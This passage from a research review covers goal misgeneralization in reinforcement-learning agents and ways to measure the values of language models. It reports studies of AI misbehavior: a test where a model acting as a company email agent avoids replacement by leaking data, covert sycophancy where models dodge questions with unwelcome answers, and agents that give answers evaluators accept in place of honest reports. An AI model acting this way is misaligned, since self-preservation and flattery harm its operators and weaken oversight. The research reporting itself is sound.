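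In the best-known demonstration, Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end.

"Move right" and "go to the wall" both describe this behavior, so the researchers made the wall permeable to separate them. The agent reached the wall 114 times and each time passed through and continued right. The system also contained a critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the part that chooses actions. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent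 would stop at the wall.

"Move right" may not be a complete description either. An agent that ignored the coin would still run into it sometimes, so the researchers calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. The trained agents missed it less often than that, which suggests that the coin had some influence on them. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, goal misgeneralization became much rarer.

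In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which seemed to show a preference for color over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version and concluded that the agents detected the target through one color channel of the image. The choice of channel was arbitrary, and retraining with a different seed could change an agent's preference. "Prefers color" was therefore too broad a description of what the agents had learned.

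### Levels that distinguish two goals

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how rare conflict levels can be before training fails to teach the intended goal. They classify levels by the reward at stake. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its return is the total reward it earns, with later rewards counting for less. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is *distinguishing* by a margin *C* if, for at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal:

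best possible true return − that policy's true return > *C*

Moving the cheese away from the corner usually makes a level distinguishing, but not if walls cut the cheese off from the mouse. Every policy then earns zero, so a policy that pursues the corner loses no reward. The definition requires only one policy that pursues the proxy goal to lose reward, so a distinguishing level may fail to expose another policy that pursues it.

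Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy goal loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. Training that only gets within ε of the best possible average can therefore end with such a policy if α is no larger than ε. If a share β of levels are distinguishing after deployment, the policy can lose more than β*C* on average. For example, with α = 1%, β = 90% and *C* = 0.5, it loses at most 0.01 in training but can lose more than 0.45 in deployment. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is, because it doesn't model the learner's inductive bias.

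The second theorem concerns training that minimizes the worst-case regret:

regret on a level = best possible return − the agent's return

An adversary could choose the training levels, always picking those where the agent's regret is highest. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary will choose levels with the cheese far from the corner. A policy that sees the whole level could in principle act optimally on every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. Training that gets within ε of this minimum produces an agent whose regret is at most ε on every level, and so in any deployment made up of those levels.

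This guarantee holds only if the adversary can find the distinguishing levels and the reward is correct on them. Developers may be unable to supply such a reward when they cannot observe the right answer. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training based only on feedback about behavior can guarantee that an agent will report its beliefs honestly, even if all the feedback is correct. The agent may instead learn to give answers that its evaluators would accept.

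### How many conflict levels training needs

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested their theory with three tasks on a 13 × 13 grid. In "cheese in the corner", the proxy goal is to reach the top-left corner. In "cheese on a dish", it is to reach a dish that usually shares a square with the cheese. In "keys and chests", the agent earns reward for opening chests and uses up a key on each one, and the proxy goal gives too much weight to collecting keys. Most training levels for this task had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the conflict levels had 10 keys and 3 chests.

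The researchers varied the share of conflict levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Ordinary training needed about 10% to prevent goal misgeneralization in the corner and keys tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. They also tried two methods that store levels with high estimated regret and repeatedly train on them. In the corner task, both methods worked with 1% conflict levels, and some versions worked with fewer. The more flexible method, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of stored levels. When a program calculated the best possible return on each level, ACCEL resisted goal misgeneralization in all three tasks, even with only 0.001% conflict levels.

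Such a program is rarely available, so a more realistic version of ACCEL estimated the best possible return on a level as the highest the agent had ever achieved there. In the keys task, agents seldom earned a high return by chance on levels with few chests, so this method underestimated their regret on those levels. This version did worse than ordinary training.

The availability of each target in the input also influenced which goal the agent learned, although the reward stayed the same. In the main dish experiments, six input channels showed the dish's position and only one showed the cheese's. When each had one channel, even ordinary training with very few conflict levels was fairly resistant to misgeneralization. Adding dish channels made it much more susceptible.

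Longer training helped a little. When 0.1% of the training levels in the dish task were conflict levels, ordinary training gradually stopped producing misgeneralization after 200 million steps. This fits the first theorem, since further training should reduce ε. With a smaller share of conflict levels, ordinary training did not match most of the regret-based methods even after 1.5 billion steps.

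### Checking for intact skill

An agent might earn low true reward on conflict levels because it cannot navigate them. To check, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also measured its return on agreement levels and its proxy reward on conflict levels. In both cheese tasks, agents trained with every method earned a high return on agreement levels, whatever the training mix, and proxy reward on conflict levels was high where true reward was low. A mouse that could not navigate would have scored low on both measures.

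This check supports their interpretation, but it shows only that the mouse could still reach the corner or the dish. Shah and colleagues' definition requires evidence that the mouse could have reached the cheese. One way to test this would be to train the mouse briefly on conflict levels and see whether it learned much faster than an untrained mouse.

A low return also has to be compared with the highest possible return. In the corner task, walls cut off the cheese in about 7% of the randomly generated conflict levels, so even a perfect mouse could have reached it in only about 93% of them.

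High true reward can be misleading too. In the dish task, reaching either object ends the episode, so the mouse must choose. In the corner task, it can visit the corner and then collect the cheese. The researchers' discount factor was 0.999, so cheese reached after *d* steps is worth:

return = 0.999^(*d* − 1)

A mouse that goes straight to cheese 10 steps away gets a return of 0.99. If it visits the corner first and takes 40 steps, it still gets 0.96. Because this difference is so small, a test should also record which target the mouse reaches first.

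In the keys task, the researchers had trouble defining the proxy goal. An agent needs keys whichever goal it pursues, and even the best policy may make a short detour for an extra key to open later chests sooner. One possible proxy goal gives 1 − η points for a key and η for a chest, but every value of η between 0 and 1 defines a different goal. The researchers therefore reported the average number of keys the agent was carrying. Since no conflict level had more than three chests, an agent carrying more than three keys had probably collected too many.

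That measure separates goals from skills less well than a visit to the corner does. An agent whose goal was to open chests but that had trouble finding them would also accumulate keys, and training levels with ten chests may have given it little practice at finding scarce ones. Starting the agent with a key in a level with one chest would test this skill separately. In Langosco and colleagues' earlier version of the task, the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory, so even "collect keys" may overstate how sophisticated its goal is.

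### A network that sought both cheese and corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained in mazes where the cheese was always in a 5 × 5 region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent went to it in some mazes, went toward the corner in others, and occasionally reached neither. The researchers selected about 5,200 mazes with a *decision square*, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

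The maze's layout partly predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese. A regression used three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the straight-line and path distances from the decision square to the cheese. It predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that the agent would reach the cheese. The agent was more likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was shorter.

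Mini and colleagues concluded that seeing cheese nearby made the agent more likely to pursue it, because the straight-line distance between the cheese and the decision square still mattered after they accounted for path length. The evidence is modest. Leaving that distance out lowered prediction accuracy only to 81.7%. Across 13 networks with different training regions, the distance's estimated effect was zero in three and reversed in one.

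The researchers also looked inside the network and found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through seemed to track the cheese's location. In 200 mazes, they replaced the activations in these channels with activations from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the decision square changed 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and 11% of the time when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carried mostly the cheese's location, but also some other information.

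Setting one of the 32,768 activations at this layer to a high value often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze, though this worked less well for places far from the path to the corner. Editing all 11 channels was slightly more effective. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either, so other parts of the network must also have tracked the cheese.

The researchers also subtracted the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese, which made the agent much less likely to seek the cheese. Adding a similar difference, between activations with and without an open path to the far top right corner, made the agent more likely to go there. Both edits also worked when applied together. The reverse edits had little effect: adding the cheese difference did not increase cheese-seeking, and subtracting the corner difference did not reduce corner-seeking.

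Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursues several goals depending on context. The interventions show that the cheese and the corner influence its route in partly separate ways. But subtracting the cheese difference usually had the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze, and removing the cheese would change the behavior of any agent that gave it some value. The result therefore doesn't show whether the network has two separate goals or one goal that includes both targets.

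### Explaining intermediate success

A mouse that reaches the cheese in half of the conflict mazes might have two tendencies that different layouts activate. It might instead have a single goal that gives value to both targets. Suppose the cheese is worth 1 and the corner 0.6, each step multiplies the value by 0.95, and the episode ends when the mouse reaches either. It should choose the cheese when:

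0.95^(steps to cheese) > 0.6 × 0.95^(steps to corner)

This holds unless the cheese is at least about 10 steps farther away than the corner. With the same goal, the mouse would score 50% on a test where half of the mazes met that condition and 100% on a test where none did.

Poor navigation could also produce a score of 50%, since a mouse that always heads for the cheese might get stuck half the time. The table shows how further tests could distinguish between the three explanations.

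| Explanation | Mazes with only one target | Mazes with both targets | What changes the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two context-dependent tendencies | Usually reaches it, if the context activates that tendency | Rarely reaches neither | A cue such as nearby cheese, even when path lengths stay the same |
| One goal that values both | Reaches it | Rarely reaches neither | The relative lengths of the paths |
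| Seeks cheese but navigates poorly | Often fails to reach the cheese | Often reaches neither | The difficulty of the route to the cheese |

Mini and colleagues' regression doesn't clearly favor either of the first two explanations, because a mouse with one weighted goal would also seek nearby cheese more often. The effect of straight-line distance is some evidence for context-dependence, since only the path's length affects the reward. But a mouse with a single goal might misjudge path lengths by relying on straight-line distance.

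Shah and colleagues found an intermediate case in a game where an agent collects apples, avoids monsters and picks up shields for protection. They trained the agent on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. In the longer episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then no longer needed shields. It still collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes, but it did not collect only shields. The researchers place its goal in the middle of a range from "prefer shields when there are monsters" to "always prefer shields". An agent that switches between these two goals could also produce such average counts, so telling the two explanations apart would require examining the agent's choices one at a time.

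### Comparing costs and candidate goals

A classifier can give either label equally easily, but a mouse in a maze may be 5 steps from the cheese and 30 from the corner. A good test should therefore vary both path lengths. The mouse's preference, measured in steps, would be how much farther away the preferred target must be for the mouse to choose each target equally often. Steps give both targets a common scale, which is hard to find for features such as language and text type.

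The test should also include more than two candidate goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object with a particular color and shape, then trained many of them to find a different object. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. They then gave every object a score for each agent. As in the feature-strength study, the difference between two scores predicted the log-odds of the agent reaching one object before the other.

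Scores based on three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, even though nothing in training required this. Brown and Young also treated "neither" as an option and set its score to zero. An object can outscore another and still have a negative score, which means the agent usually doesn't pursue it. A test that recorded only which of two objects the agent chose would not show this.

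Goals from earlier training often persisted. An agent trained to find a blue diamond and then a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds more than an agent trained only on the red cross. The list of candidate goals should therefore include goals from earlier stages of training. Shape usually mattered more than color in these experiments, the reverse of Langosco and colleagues' result with the yellow gem. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so they could not measure how much an agent's preferences vary across repeated training runs.

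## From feature pairs to the values of language models

Experimenters cannot physically separate honesty from kindness the way they can move cheese to another part of a maze. Predictions about which value a language model would favor in a conflict are therefore partly extrapolated from simpler tests, in which the competing cues are properties such as language and text type.

### The case for extrapolating

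The most direct support comes from the feature-strength study, which repeated some of its contests with whole behaviors in place of the labels X and Y. In the code example, this would mean training a model to reply cheerfully to Spanish code and gloomily to English prose, then seeing which tone it used for Spanish prose. The researchers trained models to be cheerful or gloomy, truthful or lying, and sycophantic or candid. In every pair where one feature was clearly stronger, the feature that won the labeling contest also won the behavior contest, and models followed it about 90% of the time on average. They followed it slightly more often when the behavior was refusing requests, and about 80% of the time for caution and disclosure.

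The training method made little difference to which features the models relied on. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, led models to favor the same features as ordinary fine-tuning did. The researchers also trained a reward model, which scores replies so that reinforcement learning can favor the better ones. When the better replies in its training data shared a style, the reward model relied on the same style features that models had favored in the labeling tests.

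The reward-model result bears most directly on values. In the other experiments, the competing features were in the input and determined when a model would be cheerful or dishonest, so they were triggers rather than goals. A reward model scores the replies themselves, so if it learns a stylistic shortcut, its scores will push models trained on them toward that style.

This would be worrying if the ranking of features carried over, because lying, harmful advice and sycophancy were among the weakest. Suppose every accurate reply in a developer's preference data is also formal and every false one is casual. The reward model might then learn mainly to reward formality. The problem probably isn't limited to one small model, since the ranking was similar in models from several developers. A low rank for lying means that training does not readily make a model sort text by its truth, but it doesn't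 measure how much the model values honesty.

### Where the pattern weakens

When six features competed at once in the study, however, the rankings from pairs no longer carried over straightforwardly, and the results from probes and fine-tuned models matched less closely on which features were strong. A real reply has far more than six properties that could earn it a good score, so this failure may matter more than the success with pairs.

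Model size also affects the results. In Qwen3.6-27B, which is about 16 times as large as the model in the main experiments, every safety-relevant feature became stronger under fine-tuning, with a large gain for harmful advice and smaller gains for the rest. Naming the intended feature in the prompt also worked well at this size, even for lying. A ranking from a small model may therefore understate how readily a much larger one learns to tell honest from dishonest text. The small model was hard to correct. When the researchers gave it a third cell of training data to favor the weaker feature, most of the failures involved safety behaviors such as lying.

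The behavior experiments used features from an earlier list of 21. Their strongest results are for well-separated pairs, and they provide little evidence about near ties, where retraining can change which feature wins. The researchers say more work is needed on topics including reinforcement learning and models that act rather than classify.

### One set of cheese preferences, two values

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, gave two models identical demonstrations, but the models ended up with different values. Both models started as the base version of Llama 3.1-8B, an open model. A base model has been pretrained but not yet trained to act as an assistant. The researchers wrote two versions of a Model Spec, a document describing how a model should behave. One version explained a set of cheese preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other explained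 the same preferences by an attachment to American culture.

Each copy trained on synthetic documents that discussed one of the specs. The researchers call this stage midtraining because it falls between pretraining and fine-tuning. The pro-America texts in the released *Model Spec Midtraining* collection include a survey of the cheeses Llama likes and a review of a Californian Monterey Jack written in Llama's name.

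The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same chat transcripts, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy then preferred more affordable items in areas such as art, transportation and fashion. The second endorsed more pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions. The researchers repeated the training with four seeds. They also trained control models on the documents and general instruction data, without the cheese preferences. These models showed the new values less strongly, so the cheese data strengthened the values beyond what training on the documents had produced.

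Li and colleagues point out that the cheese data also fit a model with no values beyond certain preferences about cheese. Such a model might choose a cheap painting over an expensive one about half the time. A tester who knew only about affordability and patriotism could mistake this for equal weight on the two values.

Li and colleagues tested affordability with choices between items and patriotism with political opinions, so the experiment did not set the two values against each other. A conflict test might offer a choice between an expensive American car and a cheap imported one. The results show that each copy acquired the value in its documents, but without such a test, they don't show which value would determine the choice if a model had some of both.

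Even so, the result makes it harder to predict values from a fixed ranking of features. Affordability and patriotism predicted the cheese preferences equally well for both copies, but the copies had different prior knowledge, which made a different explanation easier for each to learn. The rankings in the feature-strength study may have transferred between models partly because those models were trained on similar text.

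One reply is that this fits the account of features quite well, because earlier training also affects availability. Warstadt and colleagues found that language models came to prefer grammatical features only after much more pretraining. A developer could account for prior knowledge by measuring preferences again after midtraining. The cheese experiment is also an extreme case, because its documents described the model's own tastes and gave the reason for them, which ordinary web text seldom does.

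Li and colleagues also tested the method by placing models in the role of a company's email agent that discovers it may be replaced and can prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking company data. The fine-tuning examples were simple conversations with a single exchange.

| Model | Misaligned actions before | Fine-tuning with written-out reasoning | Midtraining and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
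| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Midtraining and fine-tuning each did much worse alone than combined. With enough examples, however, fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on written-out reasoning did about as well as the combination, and both reduced misaligned actions to nearly zero. It is therefore unclear whether the documents would still help after the much heavier training that leading models receive.

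### Whether later training erases the effect

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), published two months earlier, reported a less encouraging result. The researchers trained three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The first was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose an aligned action, the second on documents about systems that choose a misaligned one, and the third skipped this stage. All three then went through reasoning training on mathematics, coding and question answering.

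On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three versions ranked in the expected order. The differences were smaller than in the earlier work that supplied the documents, and they tended to disappear with reasoning training. On most tests of chat behavior, the version that had read about misaligned systems did about as well as the one that had read about aligned systems, and on one benchmark it did better. The three versions did not differ significantly on average across tests in which they acted as agents. The researchers suggest that reading about AI alignment may have made the subject more salient, whether the documents described aligned or misaligned systems.

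This doesn't directly contradict Li and colleagues, because OpenAI's documents were fictional scenarios rather than discussions of a spec, and no alignment fine-tuning followed them. Without that fine-tuning, the experiment resembles Li and colleagues' midtraining-only condition, which they found much weaker than midtraining and fine-tuning together. OpenAI mentions a shortage of text as a possible explanation, but this is less likely, since its documents came to about 340 million tokens (words or parts of words) and Li and colleagues used only 41 million for their larger models. OpenAI also trained only one model per condition, so differences between random seeds could have hidden a small effect or created one.

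Other evidence on persistence is mixed. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which used documents to teach models compassion for animals, raises the concern that later training would "wash out" such values. It also cites work by Tice and colleagues, who had created the documents that OpenAI used. They found that the effects of pretraining on stories about AI lasted through later training. For now, a test on a model before reasoning training is weak evidence about the finished model. Researchers could address this by repeating the test after each stage of training.

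### Choosing which values to compare

In a feature contest, the experimenter picks both candidates and makes sure that each fits the training data. For the values of an assistant, nobody has a complete list of candidates. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, worked from a list of 3,307 values that earlier researchers had found in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. The number of possible pairs is:

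3,307 × 3,306 / 2 ≈ 5.5 million

Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which two values conflict. In one, an internet company asks whether it should charge poor rural communities less than rich urban ones, which sets social equity against business effectiveness. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for the lower price, while GPT-4.1 emphasized profit. At least two of the 12 models differed meaningfully in over 220,000 scenarios. Even if every scenario had tested a different pair of values, 300,000 would cover less than 6% of the possible pairs. The list of values also leans toward those that Claude expresses most.

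Testing every pair may be unnecessary, since the feature strengths could predict contests that the researchers had left out. If each value had a single strength, a few thousand well-chosen contests could be enough to estimate the strengths of all 3,307 values. But the tests are supposed to establish whether each value has a single strength, and the experiment with six features gives a reason not to assume this.

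Values are also harder to score than labels. A classifier outputs X or Y, but an assistant can express a value through its advice, tone, refusals or omissions. Zhang and colleagues scored open-ended replies from 0, for strongly opposing a value, to 6, for strongly favoring it. They also had three language models judge whether replies complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. The judges agreed only moderately (0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and their disagreements usually arose because they interpreted the rules differently. When judges disagree this much, a middling score may come from the judging rather than the model's behavior.

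A value can even affect which questions a model chooses to answer. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, let 20 models choose between two questions and answer the one they chose. All 20 tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. The average rating gap corresponds to choosing such a question about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, and a test that checked only whether the answers were honest would miss it.

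The best way to address this difficulty is to test the same value through several kinds of output. Li and colleagues found a preference for affordability in areas as different as art and transportation, which is better evidence of a general value than answers to any number of questions about cheese alone. The feature-strength results for tone, refusal and disclosure also suggest general values, although those behaviors were trained deliberately.

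### What 50% means in a forced choice

Many tests of values have the model choose between two options, labeled A and B, rather than write an open-ended reply. Models often favor one letter, so researchers show each pair in both orders and average the results. As with the code classifier that leaned toward X, the lean raises the log-odds of choosing a given option in one order and lowers them by the same amount in the other. If a model prefers an option by 1 nat and leans toward the letter A by 4 nats, it chooses that option 99% of the time when the option is labeled A and 5% of the time when it is labeled B. The average is 52%, but the preference alone would produce 73%. Averaging the choices cancels the direction of the lean but still hides most of the preference, which averaging the log-odds would recover.

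Researchers disagree about how to interpret a model that gives the same letter in both orders. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of how models rank possible outcomes, treats this as a way to express indifference when the question doesn't allow "neither". Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered A in both orders. When the researchers raised the sum to $10,000, it consistently took the money, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it took the car. Counting same-letter answers as a 50% preference for each option made their model of preferences much better at predicting other choices.

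Won, Jang and Kim (2026) argue in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* that the same 50% can come from a model that isn't responding to the content at all. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas with no right answer and collected 40 one-letter answers to each, half of them with the options swapped. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B every time, so it scored exactly 50%. It gave mostly the same letter in both orders on 11 of the 18 dilemmas. On the other seven it had moderately strong preferences, which the overall average obscured.

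How the researchers accessed the model also affected the results. Opus stuck to one letter on 11 dilemmas when they used Anthropic's subscription client, 7 when they connected to the model directly, and 4 after they enabled reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash stuck to one letter on all 18 when a client restricted its reasoning, but on only 4 when it could reason. Won and colleagues claim that the earlier answers measured a preference for letters, but they don't claim that the later ones reveal the models' true values. They recommend reporting the share of same-letter items beside every score and comparing it with chance, since a model answering at random would appear to stick to one letter on about 34% of the dilemmas.

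The two interpretations may each be right about different cases. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked seven open models to choose between investment portfolios, with every pair in both orders:

| Type of pair | Choices decided by position | Average strength of preference |
|---|---|---|
| One portfolio clearly better | 0% | 6.1 nats |
| Higher return against lower risk | 14% | 4.2 nats |
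| Designed to be equally attractive | 42% | 1.8 nats |

In these models, position mattered only when the preference was fairly weak, as we would expect if the lean adds to the preference and as the explanation in *Utility Engineering* requires. An additive lean can't fully explain the behavior of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which went from choosing a fixed letter on every dilemma to showing clear preferences on most of them. Reasoning doesn't reliably remove the effect of position either. When Buchanan and Foster had four small models explain their choice before making it, the estimated effect grew in all four and changed direction in one.

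Setting position aside, a 50% score could mean that neither option affects the model's choice or that both do and their effects balance. Varying the amount of one option can distinguish between these cases. GPT-4o's answers about the car changed with the sum of money, so $3,000 was probably close to a balance point. If neither money nor cars had affected its choice, it would have kept answering A at $1,000 and $10,000. This method, like varying the share of Spanish in a passage, requires options that come in amounts, so it is harder to apply to values such as honesty.

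A developer could also let the model say that it has no preference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) gave 24 models two extra answers, "Equal Preference" and "Depends". When asked about values in the abstract, the models chose one of these in 48% to 100% of comparisons, so forced choices had hidden a lot of neutrality. The extra answers don't remove the effect of position, however. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that moving the "unknown" option in questions about social bias was enough to switch 7.8% of the items between an answer and an abstention.

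A model might also have several conflicting rankings and use different ones on different occasions. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this by having seven open models choose repeatedly among 50 items of each of four kinds. One set asked which person a runaway car should kill. GPT-OSS 20B chose to kill a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to kill the old woman over the athlete. No single ranking can produce that cycle. Such cycles and similar inconsistencies were too common to be noise around one ranking, and they remained when the researchers held the wording and the order of the options fixed.

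Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings, in which the model draws one ranking and chooses according to it, with some random answers allowed. In most cases, the mixture predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking. A classifier can similarly follow language in some runs and text type in others, but here the switching happens within one trained model.

The separate rankings may not represent separate values, because similar mixtures appeared when the researchers asked which of two cities had more people. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver 3rd out of 50 in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which looks like confusion about Denver's population. No independent evidence, such as the models' written reasoning, confirms the fitted rankings, and the method became less reliable with five rankings in tests on artificial data. For at least one model,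 Gemma 4 31B, a single ranking was enough to describe its choices in the moral dilemmas.

### From choices to actions

Even a clear and consistent choice may not predict what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between outcomes, such as policies or saving the lives of people from different countries. The rankings they fitted to these choices predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translate from Chinese, as competition entries. If an entry won, the competition's sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Other language models judged the entries without knowing what was at stake.

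| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Explicit urging to do well, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The models could clearly produce better or worse work, and the judges could tell the difference, but the models didn't work better for an outcome they favored. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of motivation in other settings. That seems right about effort, but a preference could influence a model's advice or refusals without improving its essays. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues that found such effects on advice about donations.

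How well a model's stated values match its choices in detailed scenarios also depends on the question format. Mahajan and colleagues ranked 16 values by each measure and compared the rankings. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation was about 0.2 when it had to choose a side every time. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could be neutral about values in the abstract but still had to choose in the scenarios, presumably because its weak preferences no longer added noise. When neutral answers were allowed in both, the correlation for many models was close to zero or negative, since few decisive answers remained. A developer could therefore report good or poor agreement for the same model, depending on where the test allows neutral answers.

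One way around the gap is to estimate values from actions. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models' answers to dedicated questions suggested more concern for other people and the environment than their choices in strategic games, where they favored their own payoff. Estimates from one game were more useful than those answers for predicting choices in another, particularly when the estimates allowed for mistakes as well as preferences.

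Wang and colleagues also relied on actions, making the models perform whatever task they chose. The more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. Different models ranked question types fairly similarly, with a typical correlation of 0.79. For tasks from real occupations, such as finance or real estate, the correlation was only about 0.5 to 0.6, and some pairs of models showed no agreement. One model's ranking may therefore be a poor guide to another's choices in professional work, even if the two rank question types similarly.
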